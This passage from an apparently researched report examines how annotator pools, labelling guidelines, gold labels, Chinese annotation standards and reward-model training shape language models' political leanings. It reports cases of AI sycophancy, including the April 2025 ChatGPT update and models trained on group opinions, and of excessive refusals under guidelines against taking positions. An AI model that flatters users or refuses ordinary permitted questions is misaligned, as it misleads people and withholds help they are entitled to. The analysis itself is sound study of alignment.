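Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings displayed less emotional awareness. One plausible reason is that people who rate most answers favourably do less to steer a model away from poor ones. The AI judge's idea of emotional awareness may also be closer to that of liberals, which would by itself raise the scores of models trained on liberals' ratings. A fuller test would have conservatives rate the conservative-trained models too.

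The study did not measure political stance, so two models that differ in emotional awareness on gender-related prompts may still take the same position on every policy question. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the answers.

The choice of group also affected only the quality that the participants had rated. Whether women or men rated toxicity made no significant difference to the models' emotional awareness, and who rated emotional awareness made no significant difference to toxicity. However, models trained only on toxicity ratings still gained 6.8 points in emotional awareness, almost as much as the 8.3 points gained by models trained for it directly. This gain was presumably similar whichever group supplied the ratings.

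Members of each group often disagreed with one another, which limits what a provider can achieve by swapping one group for another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, alpha within the six groups ranged from 0.33 (conservatives) to 0.44 (Black participants). A provider who replaced liberals with conservatives would get a different mixture of judgements that still overlapped with the original.

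How the team recorded and combined the ratings had larger effects than choosing women's ratings over men's, which made a difference of 3.4 points. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points from its level before training. Training on the majority's rating, which discards disagreement, lowered it by 15.8 points, 8.4 fewer. Training only on answers that all raters had scored alike lowered it by 3.9. Using every rating provides more data than the majority vote, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for its advantage, because averaging also leaves only one rating per answer and lowered toxicity by 22.9 points. When the team reduced the five-point ratings to agree or disagree, toxicity fell by 19.8 points, 4.4 fewer than with the full scale.

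### Everyday judgements from a broader pool

Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country, but still ended up with too few conservatives and older adults. PRISM, a wider-reaching dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records how people from 75 countries rated models' answers in their own conversations. Bhatia and colleagues based their test questions on its prompts. PRISM also separates everyday conversations from those about values or controversial topics, so a researcher can compare, say, British and Mexican annotators on one kind of conversation at a time.

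A diverse group of annotators is of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues, who created the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, compared the preferences of 21 leading models with those of 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues, Zhang's team found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Zhang's team therefore proposes ways to generate more varied answers for people to compare.

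A small experiment at Stanford used PRISM to test for "subliminal preference transfer", in which a model acquires opinions common in its annotators' country from their judgements about unrelated matters. The researchers took about 600 pairs from annotators in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only everyday conversations. They trained four copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and compared the results with public opinion in each country, using a set of 2,556 survey questions.

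No model matched opinion in its own annotators' country reliably better than opinion in the other countries. All four came closest to American and British opinion, including the two trained on Chilean and Mexican judgements. The American and British models differed slightly in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. A classifier could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

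The experiment used a small model and few pairs, so it could easily have missed a weak effect. Its result is still what we would expect from the value gap, since two answers about booking a hotel rarely differ in stance. In the work of Graham and colleagues, by contrast, the economics answers that changed GPT-4.1's views on crime themselves leaned left or right.

### Training on a group's opinions

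Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used pairs of replies that differed mainly in stance. They based the preferences on Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys instead of hiring annotators. A language model turned each survey question into a possible user message, then wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For Democrats, the chosen reply argued for the answer Democrats had given most often, and the rejected reply argued for another. They built sets this way for 13 groups, including Republicans, women, men and people at different income levels. The two political sets contained 28,170 pairs each.

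This resembles a pool of annotators who always vote for their group's most common opinion, so the effect should be stronger than with real annotators. The team trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and tested them on about 265 new questions. After training on the Democratic set, the models favoured the Democrats' most common answer on an average of 53% of questions, up from 40%. After training on the Republican set, they favoured the Republicans' most common answer on 42%, up from 35%. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten replies, so it doesn't establish what the model would write itself.

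The same number of pairs moved the models about twice as far toward Democrats as toward Republicans. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models already leaned toward Democratic opinions and that training against an existing lean is harder. This would fit the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that DPO mostly strengthens stances a model already tends to take.

The team also looked for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They gave the models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. In all 200 cases, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' opinions became more affirming toward the poster, and models trained on Republicans' opinions became less so. The gap between them was about 0.3 on a five-point scale. The decrease appeared in all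 four models and the increase in three.

Training on Democrats' opinions did not make the models more flattering in every respect. They became less likely to accept the author's account of the conflict, and they abandoned fewer correct answers when a user questioned them. Some of the change may also reflect the opinions themselves. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-trained model blamed the employer, whereas its Republican-trained counterpart defended workplace rules. The most similar question in the training data was whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups chose replies that took opposite sides.

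### Removing inconsistent annotators

A provider may also select annotators for consistency, which can change the majority's verdict even though it appears unrelated to viewpoint. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how far each person's ratings of similar prompts diverged. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

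The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Selecting for consistency therefore makes this pool stricter. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing people, but the analysis gives them as the gap between the two halves.

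Demographic traits and ideology explained little or none of the inconsistency. A provider could therefore make its annotator pool stricter about harm without much changing its mix of ages, ethnicities and political views, and an audit of those traits would miss the change. Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish how much such a change would alter a trained model.

Their explanation for the inconsistency comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Annotators can be similarly inconsistent when they judge an answer that avoids taking sides. In PRISM, the same person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply can seem balanced or evasive,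 and the rating may depend on which impression comes to mind first. When annotators have no firm view, their politics may matter less than the wording of the task and the instructions they receive.

### When the choice of annotators matters

Ali and colleagues varied real annotators but did not measure stance. Zhao and colleagues measured stance, but they used survey answers instead of annotators. Neither experiment therefore shows how a real annotator pool affects a model's political views, but the formula for the KL-penalised optimum can at least indicate how large that effect might be in theory.

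Suppose that 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives prefer the supporting answer to the opposing one on some question. A pool with equal numbers of both will pick the supporting answer 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a model that was evenly divided before training would then support the position in 88% of its answers. Replacing a fifth of the annotators, all liberals, with conservatives would make the pool 70% conservative. It would then pick the supporting answer 45% of the time, and the model would support the position in only 12% of its answers.

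The real effect is likely to be much smaller, because the example assumes that every pair on the question offers both stances, that annotators choose by stance rather than clarity or length, and that training reaches its optimum. Even with pairs built to express one party's opinions, Zhao and colleagues raised the match with that party by only 7 to 13 percentage points. When real people rated toxicity and emotional awareness in Ali and colleagues' study, the choice of group made a difference of 3 to 5 points.

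The choice of annotators should matter most when a provider collects many pairs of opposing answers to a contested question and the available annotators are almost evenly split. A modest change in who gets hired can then reverse which answer the majority prefers. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer, hiring different annotators will have little effect on the model's stance.

A provider that records who made each judgement can check for this. It can count how often each group of annotators chose each side in pairs where the answers differ in stance. It can also repeat OpenAI's test with left-out annotators on these pairs alone, dividing people by their political views. If a reward model trained on one group predicts the other group's choices much less accurately, the result depends on whom the provider hired. An outsider who has only the chosen and rejected answers can measure which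 side the annotators favoured overall, but can't tell whether they were expressing their own views or following their guidelines.

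## Instructing, checking and removing annotators

A provider can also influence judgements without changing the annotators, by giving them all written guidelines with the same criteria for judging answers. Annotators then mark the answer that fits the guidelines, which may not be the one they personally prefer, and the provider can check whether they have done so.

### How wording decides which answer wins

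Suppose a user asks whether nuclear power is safe, and annotators compare two short, accurate replies. One is that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. The other is that the Chernobyl accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. Most annotators will pick the first if the guidelines read "prefer the answer that gives a better idea of the average risk", and the second if they read "prefer the answer that better prepares the reader for the worst case". Neither instruction mentions nuclear power, and either would look reasonable on its own.

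Guidelines can also create larger majorities than hiring does. In the earlier example, an evenly mixed pool picked the supporting answer 55% of the time, giving it a lead of 0.2 in the reward model's scores. If an instruction gets 80% of the same pool to pick one answer, that answer's lead is 1.4, and the opposite instruction could give the other answer the same lead. Annotators only have to apply the instruction and can keep their own views.

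A vague rule leaves annotators more room to apply their personal views. A liberal and a conservative who both want to reward "the more balanced answer" may disagree about which one that is. Providers limit the influence of personal views by giving annotators definitions, sample prompts that show where the rule applies, and worked examples that explain which of two answers to prefer and why.

### How providers check compliance

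A provider mixes gold-labeled pairs into the ordinary work and counts how often each annotator agrees with those labels. Annotators who score badly get more training or are removed. This catches carelessness on factual questions, but on contested ones it teaches annotators the provider's position, perhaps more effectively than the guidelines do. A provider could ask for neutrality in its written guidelines while consistently choosing one side's answers as the neutral ones in its gold labels.

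Agreement scores can have a similar effect even if the provider has no position. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer one side on a contested topic, and the provider dismisses ten of the other 30 because they disagree with their colleagues too often. The majority's share rises from 70% to 78%, and the lead that a reward model would learn rises from 0.8 to 1.3. Someone who later examines only the dataset will see a large majority but no sign that it was once smaller.

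### Guidelines that ask for balance

OpenAI published part of its guidelines in February 2023, after users had complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. In an accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company explained that it could not foresee every request. It therefore described a few categories that reviewers (its word for annotators) used when rating answers to sample prompts. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to general ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

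OpenAI also held weekly meetings to answer reviewers' questions and clarify its guidance. Anyone investigating a slant would want to know what the company said in these meetings, since a spoken clarification can change reviewers' judgements without changing the written guidelines.

OpenAI told reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. But someone still has to decide which topics count as controversial. In *‘I can’t answer that’*, an article for *Fortune*, Kopytoff (2023) reported that a section on "culture war" topics listed abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT could supply an argument for using more fossil fuels. If a user asked for an argument in favour of genocide or terrorist attacks, it was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements rather than argue in its own voice. Moving a topic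 from one of these groups to another would change the model's answers even if every reviewer followed the rule about political groups.

The model did not always behave as the guidelines described. They called for the fossil-fuel argument "without qualifiers", so Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, asked ChatGPT to write it. ChatGPT began by declining to take a position on a controversial issue and added another qualification at the end. This was one user's test, and it has several possible explanations. The reviewers may have given more weight to the general rule against taking positions than to the exception. OpenAI had revised the guidelines in December 2022, and it may have trained that version of the model on judgements made before the revision. The company acknowledged that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of its intent.

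Refusing to answer also satisfies a rule against taking positions. The guidelines may therefore have contributed to GPT-3.5's many refusals in WildChat, but whether they did can't be determined from that dataset.

OpenAI replaced this approach with a longer public document, the first *Model Spec* (2024), which it based partly on its earlier RLHF documentation and intended as guidelines for researchers and annotators. The company considered strict rules unsuitable for many conflicts, including how to approach controversial topics, so it described default behaviours instead. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced a major revision, stressed the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. According to the commentator Zvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the revised rules include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere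 on a spectrum of opinion. An annotator who had rewarded a polite refusal under the 2023 guidelines would presumably have to mark it down under the revised rules.

The intended reader has also changed. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions addressed to the model. Outsiders can therefore read what OpenAI wants the model to do, but they can't assume that OpenAI's annotators work from the same text.

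### What xAI told its tutors

In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop the chatbot Grok. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI instructed its annotators, whom it calls "AI tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its onboarding documents also stated that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

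The second rule makes sense for whether vaccines cause autism, where presenting both sides would mislead. But facts cannot establish that only one side has merit on whether the state should ban abortion, so the tutor must rely on personal opinion or on the company's examples and corrections. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines avoided this problem by listing abortion as a topic on which the model should not take sides.

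An instruction to look for one side's faults can slant a dataset even when tutors apply it honestly. Suppose a team reviews 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning answers, all equally one-sided. If the instruction leads the team to reject 60 left-leaning answers and no right-leaning ones, 40 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning answers remain. The left-leaning share falls from 50% to 29%, although every rejected answer was one-sided. The size of any such effect at xAI would depend on whether and how the company used the tutors' flags in training.

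Other accounts of the same documents add details. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, reports that xAI advised annotators to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. The exact wording matters because this advice could mean that Grok's answers should not express racism, or that Grok should not bring up the subject. A user who asked why two neighbourhoods differ in income might get quite different answers depending on how the tutors understood it. All three accounts rely on Business Insider's investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

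On September 12, 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of its annotators, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The company told them it was reducing its team of generalist tutors and hiring specialists. The layoffs shrank the team from 1,500 to about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The evening before, xAI had asked team members to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, which would sort them by strengths and interests. More than 200 completed the tests by the Friday morning deadline.

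Neither report suggests a political motive. Losing a third of the team could still have changed the majority's judgement on some contested questions, much as dropping inconsistent annotators did in the PluriHarms data, but outsiders can't tell without the judgements from before and after the loss. Later reporting has covered other failings. For example, The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* covers sexualised images and describes a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025.

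### China's annotation standard

The Chinese government has published far more detailed guidance than OpenAI or xAI on how to instruct, test and remove annotators. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body issued *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. SAMR classes the standard as recommended, not compulsory. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft into English as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), but the draft differs from the final Chinese text in several places.

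Under the final standard, annotators must complete training and pass an exam before they start. The exam covers relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognise risky content. Companies must repeat the training and the exam periodically and whenever the rules change substantially, and must suspend or disqualify annotators who fail. Someone other than the annotator reviews each annotation. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides. A supervisor also checks samples of everyone's work.

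Arbitration can affect a model in the same way as dismissing annotators. If two annotators prefer one answer and a third prefers the other, the dataset may record only the arbitrator's verdict, so the reward model is trained without any information about the disagreement.

The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Companies must write rules for each. The safety rules must include examples of how to answer risky prompts, so that annotators can write replies that avoid the risk and guide the user in a positive direction. At least one reviewer must approve every safety item. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the company must discard the batch. This gives annotation firms a financial reason to prefer cautious answers in doubtful cases.

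The political content appears in a companion standard, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which lists 31 types of risk. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity and social stability, alongside terrorism, pornography and false information. Other groups cover discrimination, business violations and individual rights. CSET notes that the draft annotation standard treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

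In the draft, SAMR recommended that safety items make up at least 30% of the annotations for fine-tuning. The final text recommends 3% of all annotations, and at least 200 items for each type of risk. If each item counts toward only one type, the 200-item minimum requires at least 6,200 safety items. That is more than 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 annotations. The three types most directly about the state would account for at least 600 of these items. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's views on many subjects with 200 answers, but they trained it on nothing else at the same time.

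None of the standard's worked preference examples concerns a political question, but one shows how an example can teach annotators something beyond its stated purpose. The prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing before a trip. In the draft, the preferred answer was a long, admiring description and the rejected one was a brief, positive recommendation, so the two differed mainly in detail. In the final text, SAMR replaced the rejected answer with one that advises the traveller to visit Nanjing instead, and explained that this answer is not useful. The new pair also differs in attitude towards Beijing, so annotators could infer that they should reward either useful answers or answers that are favourable to the city.

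### Refusals from training and refusals from filters

When a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss a political subject, the cause may be its training or a filter that blocked the question or the answer. Snoswell mentions DeepSeek's censorship of discussion about Tiananmen Square in a passage on filters, but training could produce the same refusal. People who use only the company's website usually can't tell which is the cause.

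The companion standard calls for both filters and a model that gives safe answers without them. Providers must use keywords, classification models or other means to detect prohibited input from users. Models that run on a user's device also need a keyword-based check of their output. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. SAMR defines these answers as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a provider can't reach 90% by filtering out the bad ones. It suggests fine-tuning on safety annotations as one way to meet this requirement. If a company complies, most of the restrictions should remain when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model without the company's filters.

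This is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An investigator can ask the same questions of the company's chatbot and of a downloaded copy of the same version, run without a system prompt or web search. If only the chatbot refuses, the cause is a filter or another deployment setting. If both refuse, the cause is in training, though not necessarily in the annotators' work. The same standard requires providers to exclude a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", so the model may never have learned much about the subject. Comparing the downloaded copy with the pretrained-only version, if the company publishes it, can help separate these causes.

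An investigator should measure the stance of a model's answers as well as the number of refusals. For its own tests, a provider is supposed to have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. A model can therefore fail by declining to discuss the political system, and a critical answer may count as harming the national image, so the easiest way to pass is to answer favourably.

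Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both standards, and DeepSeek helped draft the companion standard, so these companies know the requirements well, though they may not follow them. CSET considers it unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What a leaked guideline can establish

A leaked guideline is good evidence of what a provider wanted at a particular time. It also suggests which topics to test and which slant to look for. An investigator who had read the xAI documents, for example, would compare how Grok criticises progressive and conservative ideas.

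A guideline is much weaker evidence of how the model turned out. Annotators may have misunderstood or ignored it, the pairs they judged may have hardly differed in stance, and later training may have reversed the effect. Other influences can also produce a change that seems to confirm the leak. The New York Times measured shifts in Grok's answers by applying the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, so its results don't measure the tutors' influence.

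A provider can steer a model even if its written guidelines are neutral, since the slant may be in the gold labels, worked examples or spoken clarifications. *SpecEval* (2025) aims to measure how well models conform to their providers' published rules, but conformity does not establish that the rules caused the behaviour. A model might follow a rule because of its pretraining or because another rule has the same effect.

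An investigator with access to the provider's records could test a guideline by giving the same pairs of answers to two similar groups of annotators, only one of which has the guideline, and counting how often the preferred answer changes. For gold labels, the investigator could reverse the political sides in each contested pair while keeping the quality of the arguments the same, then ask the staff who set the labels to judge the new pair. If they favour the same side both times, they are judging the stance. The investigator could also check records of dismissals to see whether the annotators who lost their jobs made mistakes on all kinds of questions or mainly disagreed with the provider on contested ones. The Chinese standard would make part of this work easier, because it requires companies to record the original and revised content of each corrected annotation, the people responsible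 and the time of each change.

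## Training a reward model on human judgements

Once a provider has a set of judgements it accepts, it trains a reward model to predict them. The provider must choose which language model to start from, which datasets to train it on, and how to turn people's conflicting judgements into one score. It may also combine that score with others, such as one for safety, and correct it for features it does not want to reward, such as length.

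### What becomes of a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer answers that take stance A and 40% always prefer answers that take stance B. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit their choices put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that was evenly divided before training takes stance A in 98% of its answers. If the annotators split 40/60 instead, the model takes stance B in 98% of its answers.

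Like the earlier example with liberals and conservatives, this assumes that annotators choose by stance alone and that training reaches the optimum, although PPO barely moved stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. It also assumes that every annotator judges the same number of pairs and that the reward model fits the judgements exactly.

A more accurate reward model would not remove the exaggeration of majority preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty distorts preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. Without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer, which they call preference collapse. If the penalty's weight, β, were 0.1 and the model initially gave both answers equally often, it would end up giving the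 majority's answer 60% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so if annotators split 60/40 between two answers, the model does too, whatever model training started from. In tests with two small models, this brought the models' answers 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did. A provider would not want to apply this method to every question, because if 40% of annotators believed a false claim about vaccines, the model would repeat it in 40% of its answers.

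### How a third answer can change the winner

With more than two kinds of answer, the result also depends on which ones the provider compares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem covers any hidden context, their term for something that affects a judgement but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. It assumes the provider compares every pair of answers equally often.

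Suppose a question about immigration can get an answer that supports more immigration, a balanced answer or a refusal. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first and the supporting answer last. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against support | Against balance | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
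| Balance | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced answer has the highest average, although 60% of the annotators prefer the supporting answer. A reward model would score the balanced answer about 0.3 above the next-highest answer. With β at 0.1, a model that gave all three answers equally often before training would give the balanced answer about 95% of the time afterwards. If the provider had left refusals out of the comparisons, training on the same annotators' judgements would have produced a model that supported immigration in 98% of its answers.

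Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In this example, the majority could mark refusals as better than balanced answers. The balanced answer's average would then fall to 40%, and the supporting answer would win with 60%.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are too well off to need information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so they vote for answers that leave it out. If the information makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of customers and ten points more useful to the other 20%, including it raises the average by 1.2 points, but 80% of customers vote against it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit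 from comparisons alone. But if strong feelings were given more weight, a small group with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

### Recording disagreement instead of averaging it away

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that all annotators find fairly good might have the same average score as one that half of them love and half hate, but the second would have a much wider range.

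In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. One study trained a reward model on these judgements without information about which criterion applied. In one version of its method, the answers themselves accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on one kind of judgement, but only 53% when it was trained on both. A provider could use such a drop as a sign that annotators were applying different standards, even if it had kept no record of those standards.

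The wider range only changes a model's behaviour if the provider decides how to use it. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version of the new method did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but only 13% when they used a pessimistic score near the bottom of the range. On political questions, a pessimistic score would presumably favour answers that no group strongly dislikes. That would not be neutral, because it would give any group with strong objections something close to a veto.

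A provider that records who made each judgement can also estimate each annotator's lean, or train a separate model for each type of annotator. Even without these steps, keeping individual ratings can affect the model's behaviour. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more with individual ratings than with majority votes.

### Weighting several scores

Providers often add several scores together, and the weights can decide which stance gets the higher total. Suppose the main reward model scores answers supporting a policy 0.1 lower than answers opposing it, while a second score, based on users' approval, rates them 0.5 higher. If the second score has a weight of 0.1, supporting answers total 0.05 less than opposing ones. If it has a weight of 0.3, they total 0.05 more. With β at 0.1, a model that started out evenly divided would support the policy in 38% of its answers under the first weight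 and 62% under the second.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An auditor therefore needs the individual reward models and the weight given to each, and should test the combined score.

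### A left lean after training on facts

The best-known evidence of political slant in reward models comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. A pair might contrast mandatory paid family leave with leave that employers choose to offer. The researchers then compared the reward models' scores for the two sides.

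They first tested three openly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models leaned more strongly. The models also differed in training data and method, so the stronger lean may not be due to size.

To test whether subjective preferences caused the left-leaning bias, the team trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that had only been pretrained, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The four training sets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods generated by language models. *Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, an MIT News article, gives as examples the true statement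 that the British Museum is in London and the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still favoured the left-leaning statements, and the bias was usually stronger in larger models.

The lean varied by topic and sometimes reversed. The terms in the team's regression add up to show that the reward models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements about labour unions 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, but scored right-leaning statements about the death penalty 0.15 higher than left-leaning ones. The gap for labour unions is slightly larger than the 0.2 that took an evenly divided model to 88% in the earlier example. However, Fulay and colleagues did not train a chat model on these scores, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

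The team considered two explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the factual datasets. The team found some in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change, but removed it before training the models described above, so it cannot explain the lean. The second was style. A reward model could learn to penalise negation, for example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used more of it. To test this, the team trained a very simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but no consistent lean on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

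Two other explanations remain plausible. The Pythia models could have picked up associations between politics and truth during pretraining, and training on facts could have brought them out. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unexpected biases. The test statements could also be partly responsible. If GPT-3.5 worded left-leaning statements more like encyclopedia entries, a reward model trained on facts would favour them for their wording. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating the training but rewarding false statements instead of true ones. If the lean reversed too, the models would be linking left-leaning statements with truth, or with features that accompany truth. If the lean stayed the same, the cause would more likely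 lie in the starting model.

### Whether honest training must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites these results to support the stronger claim that training a model to be harmless and honest must make it lean left. Hagendorff argues that honesty favours the left because denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. Harmlessness also favours it, in this view, because it emphasises preventing harm and discrimination, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which providers' principles do not mention. Hagendorff concludes that critics who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

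The argument about honesty works for disputes over facts. A truthful model will contradict people who deny that the climate is warming, and a test that counts this as slant measures the wrong thing. But no fact settles whether the law should require paid leave, and the reward models trained on facts leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Hagendorff's own account shows that the argument about harmlessness depends on which values a provider chooses to write down, so a lean that follows from that choice is predictable but not inevitable.

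Hagendorff attributes the lean mainly to post-training, but other work suggests that some of it exists before then. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that models without post-training also produced mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though usually with a milder skew than chat models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models' answers with German parties' positions, using an online voter questionnaire. The models leaned toward left-wing parties, and the larger models leaned most strongly. Fulay and colleagues saw the same size effect in reward models.

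### What the reward model inherits from its base

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a reward model is affected by the pretrained model it is built on. The researchers studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

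To measure such differences, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (relationships with others). Across 54 versions of the prompts, when asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including versions with no post-training.

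Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many. Two reward models from another team kept a large difference after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method deliberately preserved abilities of the base model.

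A provider can therefore collect balanced judgements and still get a reward model with a lean that no annotator expressed. Christian and colleagues identify pretraining as the source of bias in reward models, including the political bias that Fulay and colleagues had left unexplained. Their evidence for agency and communion is strong, but they tested one-word answers and did not measure positions on policy, and someone who prefers "Freedom" to "Love" could be on the left or the right.

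The choice of preference data also matters. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with the ratings of different groups in PRISM. Two of the reward models share a base model but learned from different preference data. The gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched religious groups was 14.9 percentage points for one and 9.9 for the other. For regions, the gap was 8.1 points for the first and 5.1 for the second. Such gaps are partly noise when some groups are small, because they compare only the two most extreme groups.

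### Comparing reward models with survey groups

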